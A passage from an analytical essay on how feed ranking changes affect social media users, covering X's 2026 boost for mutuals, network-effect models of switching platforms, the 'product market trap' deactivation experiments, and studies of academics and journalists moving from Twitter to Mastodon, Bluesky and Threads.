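Bier said that X's algorithm had been missing data about mutuals. As a result, friends appeared less often in people's replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). MediaPost's *X* (2026) described this as a coding glitch that may have filled the main feed with accounts people didn't follow. Neither article reports how long the data had been missing.

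In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) collected some users' counts of how many posts in their For You feeds came from accounts they followed.

| Date | Whose feed | Share from followed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Twitter's own figure for users in general | About 50% |
| February 2026 | Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 16% |
| February 2026 | Two people Stray persuaded to try it | 5% and 11% |
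| April 2026 | thezvi | 27% |
| July 2026, after the change | thezvi | 37% |

Only one person counted both before and after the July change, so the rise from 27% to 37% could be specific to that account, whose owner follows about 300 people and is careful about which posts to engage with. Other users described much larger changes, and one estimated that 90% of the feed now came from followed accounts. Several were delighted to see their friends again, while others complained that they now saw nobody else. All of them were still using X, so their comments can't show whether the old feed drove anyone away or the new one brought anyone back.

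The friends' boost was also meant to reduce ragebait. In August Bier, who had left the job by then, wrote on X that the previous month's change had given the model's reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude (quoted by 404 Media). The August code raises the reply weight for mutuals from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase. Bier may have been loosely describing the same change, since the weight rose by 15 points. X has published no measurement of ragebait to support his claim that it fell.

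One update that summer reportedly raised the number of original posts by 1.8% and reduced total time on X by 0.13%, or about two seconds a day for someone who spends 30 minutes a day there. These figures must come from X's own tests, because outside firms can't estimate time on an app to a hundredth of a percent.

A fall that small could be due to chance, depending on the size of the test. If the standard deviation of users' time on X is one and a half times the average, a simple comparison would need about ten million users in each group for a 0.13% gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies need fewer users if they adjust for how much each person used the app before the test.

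If the figures are right, X accepted slightly less time spent on the platform in return for more posts. That could make sense even for a company interested only in time spent, because each new post gives other people something to read. A test that changes only some users' feeds would measure the extra posts but miss most of that benefit, which goes to followers outside the test.

### Speed, reversal and rivals

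The cases differ in how quickly the feed changed, whether users could get the old one back, and whether they had another platform to move to.

| Case | Size and speed of the change | Could users get the old feed back? | Ready rival | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digg, 2010 | Whole site replaced in a day | Only some features | Reddit | US visits fell 26% in about a month and never recovered |
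| Facebook, 2017–18 | Ranking changed over several months | No | Instagram, which Facebook also owned | About two minutes less a day per user; little lasting change in daily users |
| Snapchat, 2018 | New layout for most users within weeks | Snap revised parts of it | Instagram Stories | Daily users fell 2%, then passed the old peak a year later |
| Instagram, 2022 | New layout for a test group, more recommendations for everyone | Yes, within weeks | TikTok | No published figures |
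| TikTok, 2026 | New owner and terms at once, feed changed later | The outage ended, but the ownership change stayed | Instagram, YouTube and small newcomers | Daily users fell 4–7%, then mostly recovered within two weeks |
| X, 2026 | Stronger preference for mutuals | X can adjust it at any time | Threads and Bluesky | Time reportedly fell 0.13% after one update |

Digg is the only platform in the table that collapsed, and it had the worst combination of circumstances. It changed nearly everything in a day and didn't restore the old site, and Reddit offered much the same thing. Digg users also had little to lose by moving, since those who came for interesting links from strangers could find them on Reddit right away without persuading friends to join.

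Snapchat also had a ready rival and changed nearly as abruptly, but most people used it to talk to particular friends, which a rival's feed alone could not replace. This may be why users opened the app less often instead of abandoning it, although Snap's revisions may also have helped keep them.

These explanations fit the cases, but six cases are too few to test them. Digg differs from the others in size, technical failures and period as well as in its redesign, and any of those other differences might have mattered more. Instagram also pulled back too early to show what would have happened if it had continued.

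A sudden redesign has a date, so researchers can compare user numbers before and after it. Platforms also make frequent small adjustments to their ranking weights. If these slowly made a feed worse, users might leave gradually over several years, and researchers would have no "before" period to use for comparison.

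## Why dissatisfied users stay and how departures spread

A feed can get worse for years while hardly anyone leaves, because much of a platform's value comes from the other people on it (the network effect), and someone who leaves alone gives that up. On a new platform, they also have to find people to follow, attract followers again and learn how everything works. Some people stay out of habit, since opening a familiar app takes little thought.

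### A choice that depends on other people

A person will move when the value of the new platform, minus the cost of moving, is greater than the value of staying. Both values depend on where the person's contacts are. If someone has N contacts and k of them have already moved, the condition is:

F(new) + b × k − C > F(old) + b × (N − k)

F is the value of each platform's feed apart from the person's contacts, b is the value of each contact, and C is the cost of moving, including the effort of rebuilding and the pull of habit. For now, we assume that people who move close their old accounts.

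Suppose ten friends all follow one another, so each has nine contacts, and each contact is worth 1 point. They all dislike their current feed, which is worth −2. A rival's feed is worth 1, and moving takes away 2 points. Staying is worth −2 + 9 = 7 to each of them, and moving alone is worth 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so nobody moves. If all ten moved together, each would get 1 + 9 − 2 = 8, but no one can arrange that alone.

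The table also shows what happens if the old feed gets much worse and falls to −8.

| Friends who have already moved | Staying, feed worth −2 | Staying, feed worth −8 | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 9 | −2 | −8 | 8 |

A person moves only after five friends have gone if the feed is at −2, but after two if it is at −8. Nobody goes first in either case, so counting departures wouldn't distinguish the mildly irritated group from the one close to leaving. If two friends left for unrelated reasons, the other eight would stay with the feed at −2 and follow them with it at −8.

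The value of each contact, b, differs between platforms. It was probably low on Digg, where people came for strangers' links, and high on Snapchat, where they came to talk to friends. A platform that fills its feed with recommendations may therefore make it easier for people to leave, unless the recommendations are good enough to keep them there.

### Paying for everyone to leave

The ten friends would like to be together on a different platform. Other users wish a platform didn't exist and use it only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this second situation a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*.

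Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to use an app. The table shows the app's value to Ana, and Ben's position is the same.

| | Ben uses it | Ben doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uses it | −2 | 1 |
| Ana doesn't use it | −5 | 0 |

Ana is better off using the app whether Ben uses it (−2 instead of −5) or not (1 instead of 0). The same is true for Ben, so both use it and each gets −2, although each would get 0 if neither used it. If a researcher offered Ana money to give up the app while Ben kept it, she would want at least 3, which makes the app look good for her. But she would pay up to 2 to remove it for both of them.

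Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students both kinds of question in the summer of 2023. The main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students repeatedly chose between keeping their accounts active and deactivating them for four weeks in return for a given sum. The researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer for a randomly selected student, who would receive it only if it exceeded a sum the student had accepted. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for too much could lose them a deal they wanted.

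| Who would deactivate for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| This student, after the researchers had made offers to all the other participants at the university | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participants at the university, including this student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The drop from the first row to the second, 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram, measures the network effect. It covers only the effect of fellow students, who participants estimated made up about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram. Most of the value remained, which suggests that students either cared a lot about the rest of the app or doubted that many others would accept the offers.

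Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone deactivate. The Instagram average therefore reflects strong feelings among a minority, and the median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid about $10 to agree. People who didn't use TikTok would pay an average of $65 for others to give it up, more than its users would. People who didn't use Instagram would pay an average of $39, but that figure comes from only 25 people.

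The researchers also asked users who would rather the platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer for both apps, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, compared with 11% of the Instagram users. Reluctant users seem to stay on Instagram mainly because of the people they know, while habit and the feed itself matter more on TikTok.

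### How far to trust the trap experiments

The campus-wide deactivation never took place. The researchers had told students they would carry one out at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel contained about 7% of undergraduates at the average university in the study. The researchers acknowledge that this "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, and even if it had been reached, only one student per university would have made the decision, so they had little money at stake. In a later registry entry under the same title, Bursztyn (2025) calls the design a "hypothetical-valuation survey". Still, students who thought the deactivation more likely were no less willing to pay for it.

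Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The results therefore probably overstate how many students feel trapped, though 39% is still high.

Different answer scales could have widened the gap between the questions. Students could say they would pay for a campus-wide deactivation but not for deactivating alone, since anyone can leave an app for free. To check this, the researchers assumed that everyone who had asked for no money to deactivate alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average student would still have wanted $38 to leave TikTok and $19 to leave Instagram, so the scales don't explain why students went from wanting money to deactivate alone to being willing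 to pay for a campus-wide deactivation.

A harder problem is that users rank the apps differently when asked about payment than when asked directly. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for the campus-wide break. Both sets of answers may be sincere, since four weeks without TikTok on one campus in summer differs from a world without it. But none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the share of users who are trapped.

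A general dislike of phones or apps is unlikely to explain why people want others to quit social media. When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, the average user wanted money before agreeing to a campus-wide deactivation, and only 5% preferred a world without map apps. The experiment doesn't rule out a dislike of social media companies. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

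The figures changed between versions. The working paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), gave TikTok amounts of $59 for leaving alone and $28 for everyone leaving. Donaldson (2026) still quotes these older figures in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather*, an article about *Bad Networks*, a related theoretical paper by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton.

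*Bad Networks* uses a mathematical model to explain how people could become trapped on a platform. A few "instigators" join early because they enjoy the visibility. "Resistors", who dislike it, join later because they would lose too much socially by staying away. Once everyone has joined, one person's departure hardly changes the size of the network, so it does little to make leaving easier for the others. The student survey is only part of the evidence for this model.

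Platforms can also make leaving worse without improving the feed. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X hides full threads, so a user who is tired of X's ranking loses access to conversations by closing an account. Students in the experiments weren't asked about ranking, so the results can't show how much of the wish to be rid of these apps comes from the feed.

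### How joining spread among academics

If people wait for one another, their contacts' moves should affect their own. The study of academics who joined Bluesky is the largest test of this. Quelle and colleagues had records of whom 276,431 academics followed on X, and searched for those academics among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts opened by 10 December 2024. Only 53% of the matched academics used the same handle on both platforms, so the researchers also compared names and profile descriptions. They used software to shortlist up to 30 possible accounts for each person, and a language model trained on hand-checked examples to decide whether any was a match.

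In a test, the shortlists contained about 87% of true matches, and the model identified 93% of the matches it was shown. The method may therefore have missed about a fifth of the academics who joined, though false matches would raise the count.

About 18% of the academics joined Bluesky. The share was 27% among those who had used X at all since the start of 2024, and it ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. People with more followers, more posts and a more central place in the network were more likely to join, even though they seemed to have the most to lose by moving.

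Contacts often join at similar times, but that doesn't prove they influence one another. Two sociologists who follow each other may both dislike an announcement and react on the same day. Researchers call the tendency of similar people to be connected "homophily", and it can produce the same pattern of timing as influence.

On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X nationwide. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian academics in the panel joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37% of the panel as a whole. Brazil lifted the ban that October after X paid a fine, according to a news report cited in *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025).

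The ban didn't apply to academics elsewhere, but some of them followed Brazilians. Before the ban, people with and without Brazilian contacts had been joining at broadly similar rates. Afterwards, those who followed at least four Brazilian academics were over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two-thirds of the increase came in the first week. If the 7% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it amounts to a few extra joiners per 10,000 people, because so few joined that month.

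The natural experiment can't show exactly why those people joined, because their Brazilian contacts had both appeared on Bluesky and vanished from X, which made their X feeds emptier. Both are network effects, but only the arrivals on Bluesky involve one person's move encouraging another's.

To cover the whole period, the researchers compared two groups of academics, those whose contacts had just joined and those whose contacts hadn't. They matched people on 225 characteristics measured at least a week earlier, including field, country, activity and how many contacts had already moved. The chance of joining roughly doubled the day after a contact's move and returned almost to normal within a week. The effect was largest when the two people followed each other, and it grew with the number of contacts who had moved.

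In a simple comparison without matching, similarity between contacts accounted for 62% of the apparent influence of one contact's move and up to 93% when three or more contacts moved. Even the matched estimate may be too high, because matching can't account for something that annoyed two contacts on the same day. Even doubled, the chance of joining was small. If 18% of people join over about 700 days at a steady rate, about 3 in 10,000 of those remaining join on any given day, so most people whose contact moved didn't follow that week.

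### Simple and complex contagion

Researchers describe the spread of behaviour by analogy with disease. In simple contagion, each contact who has adopted a behaviour gives a person another independent chance of adopting it, as each infected colleague gives a person another chance of catching a cold. If m contacts have adopted it and each passes it on with probability β, the chance of adopting it is:

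P = 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour only after enough contacts have done so. If someone follows k people and m of them have adopted it, the condition is m/k ≥ φ, where φ is that person's threshold. The ten friends in the earlier example behave this way, since a person whose feed is worth −2 waits until five of the other nine have moved.

The table compares the two for someone who follows 200 people, with an invented β of 2% and a threshold of 15%.

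| Contacts who have moved | Chance of moving, simple contagion | Complex contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Stays |
| 5 | 10% | Stays |
| 10 | 18% | Stays |
| 30 | 45% | Moves |

Under simple contagion, a new platform's early users can bring in others one by one, even if they are few and scattered, but under complex contagion, the platform has to win over a large part of a group before anyone else in it will join.

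Theory predicted that a move as difficult as changing platforms would spread by complex contagion, but Quelle and colleagues found the opposite. They simulated four kinds of joiners, trained software to tell them apart, and applied it to 49,510 academics who had joined Bluesky.

| Kind of joining | All joiners | Least invested quarter on X | Most invested quarter on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | 63.6% | 47.6% | 71.9% |
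| Response to an outside event | 31.8% | 41.6% | 25.3% |
| Complex contagion | 3.6% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Spontaneous | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

These shares are approximate. The software scored only 0.70 out of 1 on simulated joiners whose type the researchers knew. It also had no category for homophily, so some of the people it labelled as simple contagion may have joined without any influence. The matched comparison attributed about 44% of joining among people with a recently moved contact to similarity. However, a separate test supports the main result. Academics with more contacts tended to join earlier. Simple contagion predicts this because people with more contacts have more chances to catch the behaviour.

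### Keeping both accounts

Multi-homing explains how a seemingly costly move can spread so easily. The inequality for the ten friends assumed that moving meant leaving. Someone who opens a second account and keeps the first loses no contacts, so the condition becomes much easier to meet:

value of a second account > effort of opening and checking it

The rival's feed was worth 1 point to each friend. If opening an account took only half a point of effort, each friend would gain by opening one even if none of the others did, so they would not need to coordinate. They may lack only a reason to think the new platform is worth trying, and a single friend's move can provide it.

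By early 2025, most of the academics who had joined Bluesky were still active on X. The inactivity rates (17.9% for joiners and 31.4% for non-joiners) exclude deleted accounts, so the table shows shares of everyone in each group, calculated from Quelle and colleagues' counts.

| X account in early 2025 | Joined Bluesky (49,731) | Did not join (226,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or otherwise unavailable | 18.6% | 11.5% |
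| Still there but inactive | 14.5% | 27.8% |
| Active | 66.9% | 60.7% |

The researchers interpret the second account as insurance. In their view, heavy users of X have the most to lose if its owner makes changes they can't accept, so they build up a presence elsewhere while they still have the old one. This fits the finding that heavy users were more likely to join. But people who post a lot may simply be more likely to try any new platform, and account records can't show who was thinking about risk.

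Joining another platform as insurance is more useful if people can rebuild their network there quickly. Bluesky users who followed more of their X contacts on the first day stayed longer. Each additional 10 percentage points of available contacts followed that day was associated with 12.6% more active days and 9.6% more posts afterwards. Keen users may both reconnect faster and stay longer, so reconnecting may not cause all of that difference. Still, a tool for transferring contacts would plausibly help a new platform keep people.

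The study shows how opening an account spreads, which is a much smaller step than closing one. People who joined and later deleted their X accounts had joined through nearly the same mix of contagion and outside events as those who kept them. People may still have to wait for one another before leaving X, because anyone who deletes an account loses the contacts who remain. The friends in the example could all open second accounts within a month and keep using the old platform for years.

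### Triggers and causes

The number of academics joining Bluesky jumped five times during the study, each time around an outside event.

| Date | Event | Academics who joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 July 2023 | Twitter required people to log in and limited how many posts they could view | 473 |
| 19–20 September 2023 | X's leadership raised the idea of charging all users | 1,016 |
| 6–7 February 2024 | Bluesky opened to people without an invitation | 417 |
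| 31 August 2024 | Brazil suspended X | 153 |
| 6–14 November 2024 | Aftermath of the US election | 6,077 |

None of these events was a change to X's ranking, though the July 2023 limits restricted what people could see in their feeds. The ranking may still have influenced people's decisions, because people can be dissatisfied for years and leave only when an outside event prompts them to.

Suppose the platform the ten friends use announces a fee that lowers the value of staying by 3 points for each of them. If the feed is worth −2, staying falls from 7 to 4, which is still better than moving alone at −1, so nobody leaves. If the feed is worth −8, staying falls from 1 to −2, which is worse than moving alone, so all ten leave at once. They would probably say the fee drove them out, and they would have stayed without it, but a better feed would have kept them despite the fee.

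Cancelling the fee afterwards wouldn't bring them back. With all their friends on the new platform, each of them gets 10 points a day there, and going back alone would mean a feed worth −8 and no friends. The same network effect now keeps them on the new platform. If the trigger passes before many people have moved, however, those who left have good reason to return, as most of the Americans who posted on RedNote seem to have done when TikTok came back.

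The academics' records fit this account but can't confirm it, because nobody measured how satisfied the academics were with X's feed before the events. The closest substitute is whether they had mentioned Twitter itself in their tweets. Those who had were 5.2 percentage points more likely to join Bluesky than otherwise similar academics who hadn't, the largest gap for any topic the researchers tested. But the researchers counted every mention, including praise. Stated reasons for leaving are separate evidence, with the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

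About 84% of the academics who joined did so outside the five surges, on days with no particular event, so the events explain the peaks much better than the total number who joined. To learn whether the feed had made people ready to move, researchers would have to survey users about it before the next event, then check whether the most dissatisfied were the ones who left.

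## What drove moves from Twitter to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky

Researchers have studied the departures that followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 more closely than any other migration between platforms. The feed's part in them is still hard to isolate because Musk changed so much else. According to Fortune (2024), he cut Twitter's moderators from hundreds of people to a handful of contractors, restored the accounts of open white supremacists, boosted people who paid for verification, and tilted the algorithm towards inflammatory and conservative posts. The boost and the tilt changed how the feed ranked posts, and the other two changes affected which posts it had to rank, so a user who began to see more abuse couldn't tell which change had caused it.

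### Waves of sign-ups

The largest wave of moves to Mastodon came before Twitter made its For You tab the default in January 2023. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) covers 19,919 Twitter users who gave a Mastodon account in their profiles. About 7% had registered on Mastodon in the week after Twitter agreed to Musk's offer in April 2022, and 76% between 27 October and 22 November, just after he took over. Daily registrations tended to rise with the number of widely shared tweets about Musk and Twitter (a correlation of 0.737), but the researchers warn that media coverage or older dissatisfaction could have caused both.

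They compiled their list in November 2022, so it can't show whether people also moved after the For You change. But *The journalists’ exodus* (Ng and Ray, 2025), a study of journalists who used both Twitter and Mastodon, cites figures showing that Mastodon's monthly active users fell from 2.5 million in December to 1.4 million in late January. If the new default drove many people out of Twitter, they didn't go to Mastodon, its main rival at the time.

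The table lists the waves alongside the events around them. The 2023 rankings come from *Bluesky* (Quelle and Bovet, 2025), which compared the numbers of new and existing active users each day. The late 2024 entries draw on *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) and Knight Lab's *Bluesky*.

| Date | Event | Recorded movement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Twitter agreed to Musk's offer | 7% of the tracked Mastodon users registered within a week |
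| October–November 2022 | Musk took over and cut staff | 76% of them registered in under four weeks |
| January 2023 | For You became the default tab | Mastodon's active users fell |
| 3 July 2023 | Twitter limited how many posts people could read | Bluesky's second-highest ratio of new to existing users that year |
| 19–20 September 2023 | Musk suggested charging all users | Highest and fourth-highest ratios |
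| 18–19 October 2023 | X announced a $1 annual fee for new users in two countries | Third- and fifth-highest ratios |
| 21 December 2023 | X went down worldwide | Another surge on Bluesky |
| February 2024 | Bluesky stopped requiring invitations | Ratio higher than any in 2023 |
| August–October 2024 | Brazil banned X | A likely cause of a surge in new follows on Bluesky |
| November 2024 | US presidential election | 7.85 million downloads of Bluesky in the month |

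The For You default is the only ranking change in the table, and the only event without a recorded wave of sign-ups. This is good evidence against a sudden exodus over ranking, but not against gradual departures.

Bluesky admitted people only by invitation until February 2024, so sign-ups before then partly depended on how many invitations were available. Quelle and Bovet found that sign-ups were correlated with news about Twitter, but note that only surveys could establish why people switched. In *Eventful migration*, Tkacz, Cámara-Menoyo and Zhang (2025) use the 2022 move to Mastodon to argue that researchers need a broader account of migration than push and pull factors.

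### What people said about leaving

Shiffman and Wester (2025), in *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*, surveyed 813 scientists and science educators who had used Twitter for work and now used Bluesky. Nearly a third said they had mainly wanted to get away from something on Twitter. Only 4.3% said they were attracted by Bluesky's benefits alone, and most of the remaining respondents cited both those benefits and Twitter's decline.

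Participants could also explain in their own words why they had tried Bluesky. The researchers grouped the answers, and one answer could fall into several groups.

| Reason for trying Bluesky | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues had recommended it or were moving there | 354 | 43.5% |
| Dislike of Elon Musk | 244 | 30.0% |
| Twitter had become less useful | 229 | 28.2% |
| Extremism on Twitter | 93 | 11.4% |
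| Bluesky's features, including moderation tools and control over the feed | 87 | 10.7% |
| Wanted a replacement for Twitter | 63 | 7.7% |

The feed appears here only as part of the fifth group. Participants mentioned it more often when describing their use of Twitter, with 144 people (17.7%) complaining that changes to the site's management and algorithmic feeds had given them more unwanted posts relative to posts from accounts they followed. One person found it much harder to see posts from their own network.

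Fewer than one in five named the feed as a problem, and some of those may have meant advertisements or spam. But people in other groups may also have been complaining about the feed. Someone who wrote that Twitter had become less useful may have meant that colleagues' posts no longer appeared, and someone who wrote about extremists was describing posts that the feed had shown them. The largest group moved because colleagues had, and the feed may have been among those colleagues' reasons. The survey of 1,000 platform histories had the same difficulty with popularity.

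The participants were also unusually likely to have left Twitter. Shiffman, who has one of the largest followings among scientists on both platforms, advertised the survey there after advising scientists to abandon Twitter. About 40% of participants had deleted their Twitter accounts, compared with 18.6% of the academics who had joined Bluesky in Quelle and colleagues' study. People who had stayed only on Twitter, or had given up both platforms, couldn't take part.

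Participants tended to join Bluesky some time before they made it their main platform. Of those who gave a date for joining, 48% joined in 2023, but only 22% of those who gave a date for switching their main activity switched that year. Three-quarters switched in 2024, and about 30% did so in November, the month of the US election. Many people therefore already had a Bluesky account when the election prompted them to switch.

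An earlier poll by the journal *Nature* surveyed nearly 9,200 researchers in 2023, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk's management is killing Science Twitter*. More than half had used X less over the previous six months, and nearly 7% had left. Their reasons included Musk's management, fake accounts, trolls and hate speech. Again, most of these complaints are about who ran the site and what people encountered there, rather than how it ordered posts.

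Ng and Ray interviewed 11 journalists in October 2023. The main factors pushing them away from Twitter were fake news and the loss of the blue tick, the badge that Twitter had given to accounts it had verified and then began selling to anyone. Some also objected to the ranking algorithm, mostly because of how it treated their own posts. One felt that people no longer saw his work because of the algorithm, and others feared that Twitter was secretly hiding their posts. Ng told MediaWell, a site run by the Social Science Research Council, that users were frustrated when the algorithm began to favour paid content.

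A ranked feed can therefore drive people away by hiding their posts from others, even if they enjoy reading the feed. Trials like the one on X in 2023 can't detect this effect. Some of the journalists thought most of their colleagues would leave only if their posts became completely invisible.

### Movers who kept tweeting

Most people who opened accounts elsewhere went on using Twitter. For *Flocking to Mastodon*, Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023) collected about two million tweets from the weeks around Musk's takeover that linked to Mastodon servers or used phrases such as "bye bye twitter". They searched the tweets and the profiles of the people who posted them for Mastodon usernames. If a username appeared only in a tweet, they accepted it only if it matched the person's Twitter username. They identified 136,009 people this way, 21% of whom had opened their Mastodon accounts before the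 takeover.

Only 2.26% of these people had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts when the researchers collected their tweets. The group posted more and more on Mastodon until the end of November 2022, without a matching drop in its Twitter activity. People mostly used the two sites for different things. On average, 1.5% of a person's Mastodon posts were identical to their tweets. They discussed entertainment and politics on Twitter, while their most common subjects on Mastodon were the migration and Mastodon itself.

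The method misses anyone who left without announcing it. Mastodon reported more than a million new registrations between 27 October and 12 November 2022, far more than the researchers could trace.

Peña-Fernández and colleagues compared the tweets of about 2,000 people in the month before and the month after they registered on Mastodon. They call the migration unfinished because the share who tweeted at all rose slightly, from 98.49% to 99.14%, and the average number of tweets fell by only 5.4%, from 478 to 452. But they found these people through their Twitter profiles in November 2022, which excluded anyone who had already deleted their account and partly explains why nearly everyone was still tweeting. A month is also too short to detect people who left gradually.

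Ng and Ray followed 861 journalists for six months, until April 2023. Of those whose posts they could read on both platforms, about 21% posted more on Mastodon than on Twitter after the takeover, and the rest were still more active on Twitter. Only 5.7% had deleted their Twitter accounts or made them private. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers left out journalists whose Twitter accounts no longer existed when they built the sample.

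The journalists' use of Twitter fell by more than summaries of the study suggest. Ng told MediaWell that it declined 3% within six months, but the paper estimates a decline of about 3% every two weeks, which would add up to about a third in six months. Part of the fall was a return to normal after a burst of tweets about the takeover. The paper's model had a single turning point, on 27 October 2022, so it can't separate the effect of the For You default in January 2023 from everything else Musk did.

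In *User Migration across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Jeong, Nirmal and colleagues (2023) checked every morning in the summer of 2023 whether 14,270 people who had listed an account on Mastodon, Bluesky or Threads still had one on Twitter. By 27 August, 270 of the Twitter accounts (1.8%) had been deleted or suspended, mostly after Twitter became X in late July.

The table compares these counts with later ones.

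| Group | When | Gone from Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Movers to Mastodon (Bin Zia and colleagues) | Late 2022 | 2.3% deleted or deactivated |
| Journalists with accounts on both (Ng and Ray) | May 2023 | 5.7% deleted or private |
| Movers to three platforms (Jeong and colleagues) | August 2023 | 1.8% deleted or suspended |
| Researchers in the *Nature* poll (Popular Science) | Mid-2023 | Nearly 7% said they had left |
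| Academics on Bluesky (Quelle and colleagues) | Early 2025 | 18.6% deleted or unavailable |
| Scientists on Bluesky (Shiffman and Wester) | Published July 2025 | 39.9% said they had deleted |

The shares are much higher in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that many people closed their accounts long after opening new ones. But the later groups are all scientists or academics, so the increase may partly reflect who was in them.

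People's announcements that they are leaving a platform are also a poor guide to whether they leave. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) tracked people who said they were leaving X after a change to its terms of service. Only about 20% stopped posting there, and some of those may have kept reading.

Jeong and colleagues also measured whether people used the new platforms instead of Twitter or alongside it. They used a statistic called Yule's Q, which compares the number of people active on both platforms, on neither, or on only one:

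Q = (both × neither − only Twitter × only the rival) ÷ (both × neither + only Twitter × only the rival)

Q is close to −1 if people tend to choose one platform or the other, and close to 1 if people active on one tend to be active on both. If 40 of 100 movers posted on both platforms, 20 only on Twitter, 20 only on Bluesky and 20 on neither, Q would be (40 × 20 − 20 × 20) ÷ (40 × 20 + 20 × 20), or 0.33. Bluesky's actual value rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 during the summer, and Mastodon's stayed near 0.3.

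The researchers conclude that these platforms complemented Twitter. Alternatively, talkative people may post wherever they have an account, which would produce a positive Q even if using one platform didn't make the others more useful.

Losses among the movers are also weak evidence about Twitter's users as a whole. Fortune, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, wrote that X had lost "an average of 14% of its users monthly" under Musk. That can't be a month-over-month loss, because fewer than 3% of users would have remained after two years. The figure may be an average of year-over-year declines.

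### Mastodon's feed and the missing contacts

A new Mastodon user chooses a server and then has three feeds. The home timeline shows posts from accounts the user follows, the local timeline shows posts by people on the same server, and the federated timeline shows everything the server has collected from other servers.

People who moved from Twitter to Mastodon had few of their contacts there to fill the home timeline. Bin Zia and colleagues found that, on average, only 6% of the accounts a mover followed on Twitter had also moved. The median mover followed 787 accounts on Twitter, and 6% of that is about 47, close to the 48 accounts the median mover followed on Mastodon. If each account posted twice a day, the mover would have had 1,574 new posts a day on Twitter and about 95 on Mastodon.

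With so few posts, someone could read all of them, so their order hardly matters. Adding recommendations would make a bigger difference than ranking the posts from followed accounts. This may help explain why Mastodon's feed pleased many committed users but appealed less to newcomers.

People could also end up on a Mastodon server that didn't suit them, and about 4% of movers switched to another. On average, 47% of a switcher's Mastodon contacts had joined the second server at some point, compared with 11% for the first. Switchers could already read their friends' posts, because Mastodon lets people follow accounts on other servers. They may have wanted a better local timeline, since many moved from general servers to ones for a particular subject, such as history.

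### How Bluesky's custom feeds work

Bluesky gives people a chronological Following feed and lets them choose other feeds, including ones built by other users. Failla and Rossetti (2024), in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, describe this as the platform's most distinctive feature.

The maker of a custom feed writes a program, called a feed generator, that selects posts by some rule. When someone opens the feed, the program returns a list of posts for Bluesky to display. One simple feed collects posts that contain words such as "Paleontology" or "Archaeology". Others show headlines from verified news organisations, cat pictures, or posts selected by a machine-learning model. Users can save several feeds and switch between them from the home screen.

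Bluesky users can reject one algorithm and pick another without leaving the platform, while the opt-outs on Facebook and X only let users choose between the company's ranking and no ranking.

By May 2024, 18,352 people had created 39,639 feeds on Bluesky, but Quelle and Bovet found that only 139,033 of about five million users, or 2.8%, had ever liked one. The share who use these feeds is probably higher, because people can save a feed without liking it, and Bluesky keeps saved feeds private. Most feeds attracted little interest, and the average feed had two likes.

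The most popular feed on Bluesky had 16,132 likes, three times as many as any other. It was called For You and was described as a feed that "learns what you like". Bluesky later renamed it Discover. The favourite among people who liked feeds was therefore a recommendation feed of the kind that other platforms impose.

*Paper Skygest* (2026) has some evidence about how long people keep using a feed they chose. It describes a custom Bluesky feed, launched in March 2025, that recommends academic papers. The feed's average daily users rose from 889 in April to 1,147 in August. About half of its users didn't return after the first week, but those who returned used it almost as much 16 weeks later as in their second week. People who stopped using the feed may have kept using Bluesky, so these figures don't measure retention on the platform.

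In June 2024 Bluesky also made it easier for newcomers to fill their Following feed by introducing starter packs, lists of accounts that someone can follow all at once. These may have helped people stay, as reconnecting early with X contacts seems to have helped the academics stay.

### Threads and the Instagram connection

Meta launched Threads on 5 July 2023 with a single ranked feed that mixed posts from followed accounts with recommendations. After complaints, it added a chronological Following feed about three weeks later but kept the ranked feed as the main one.

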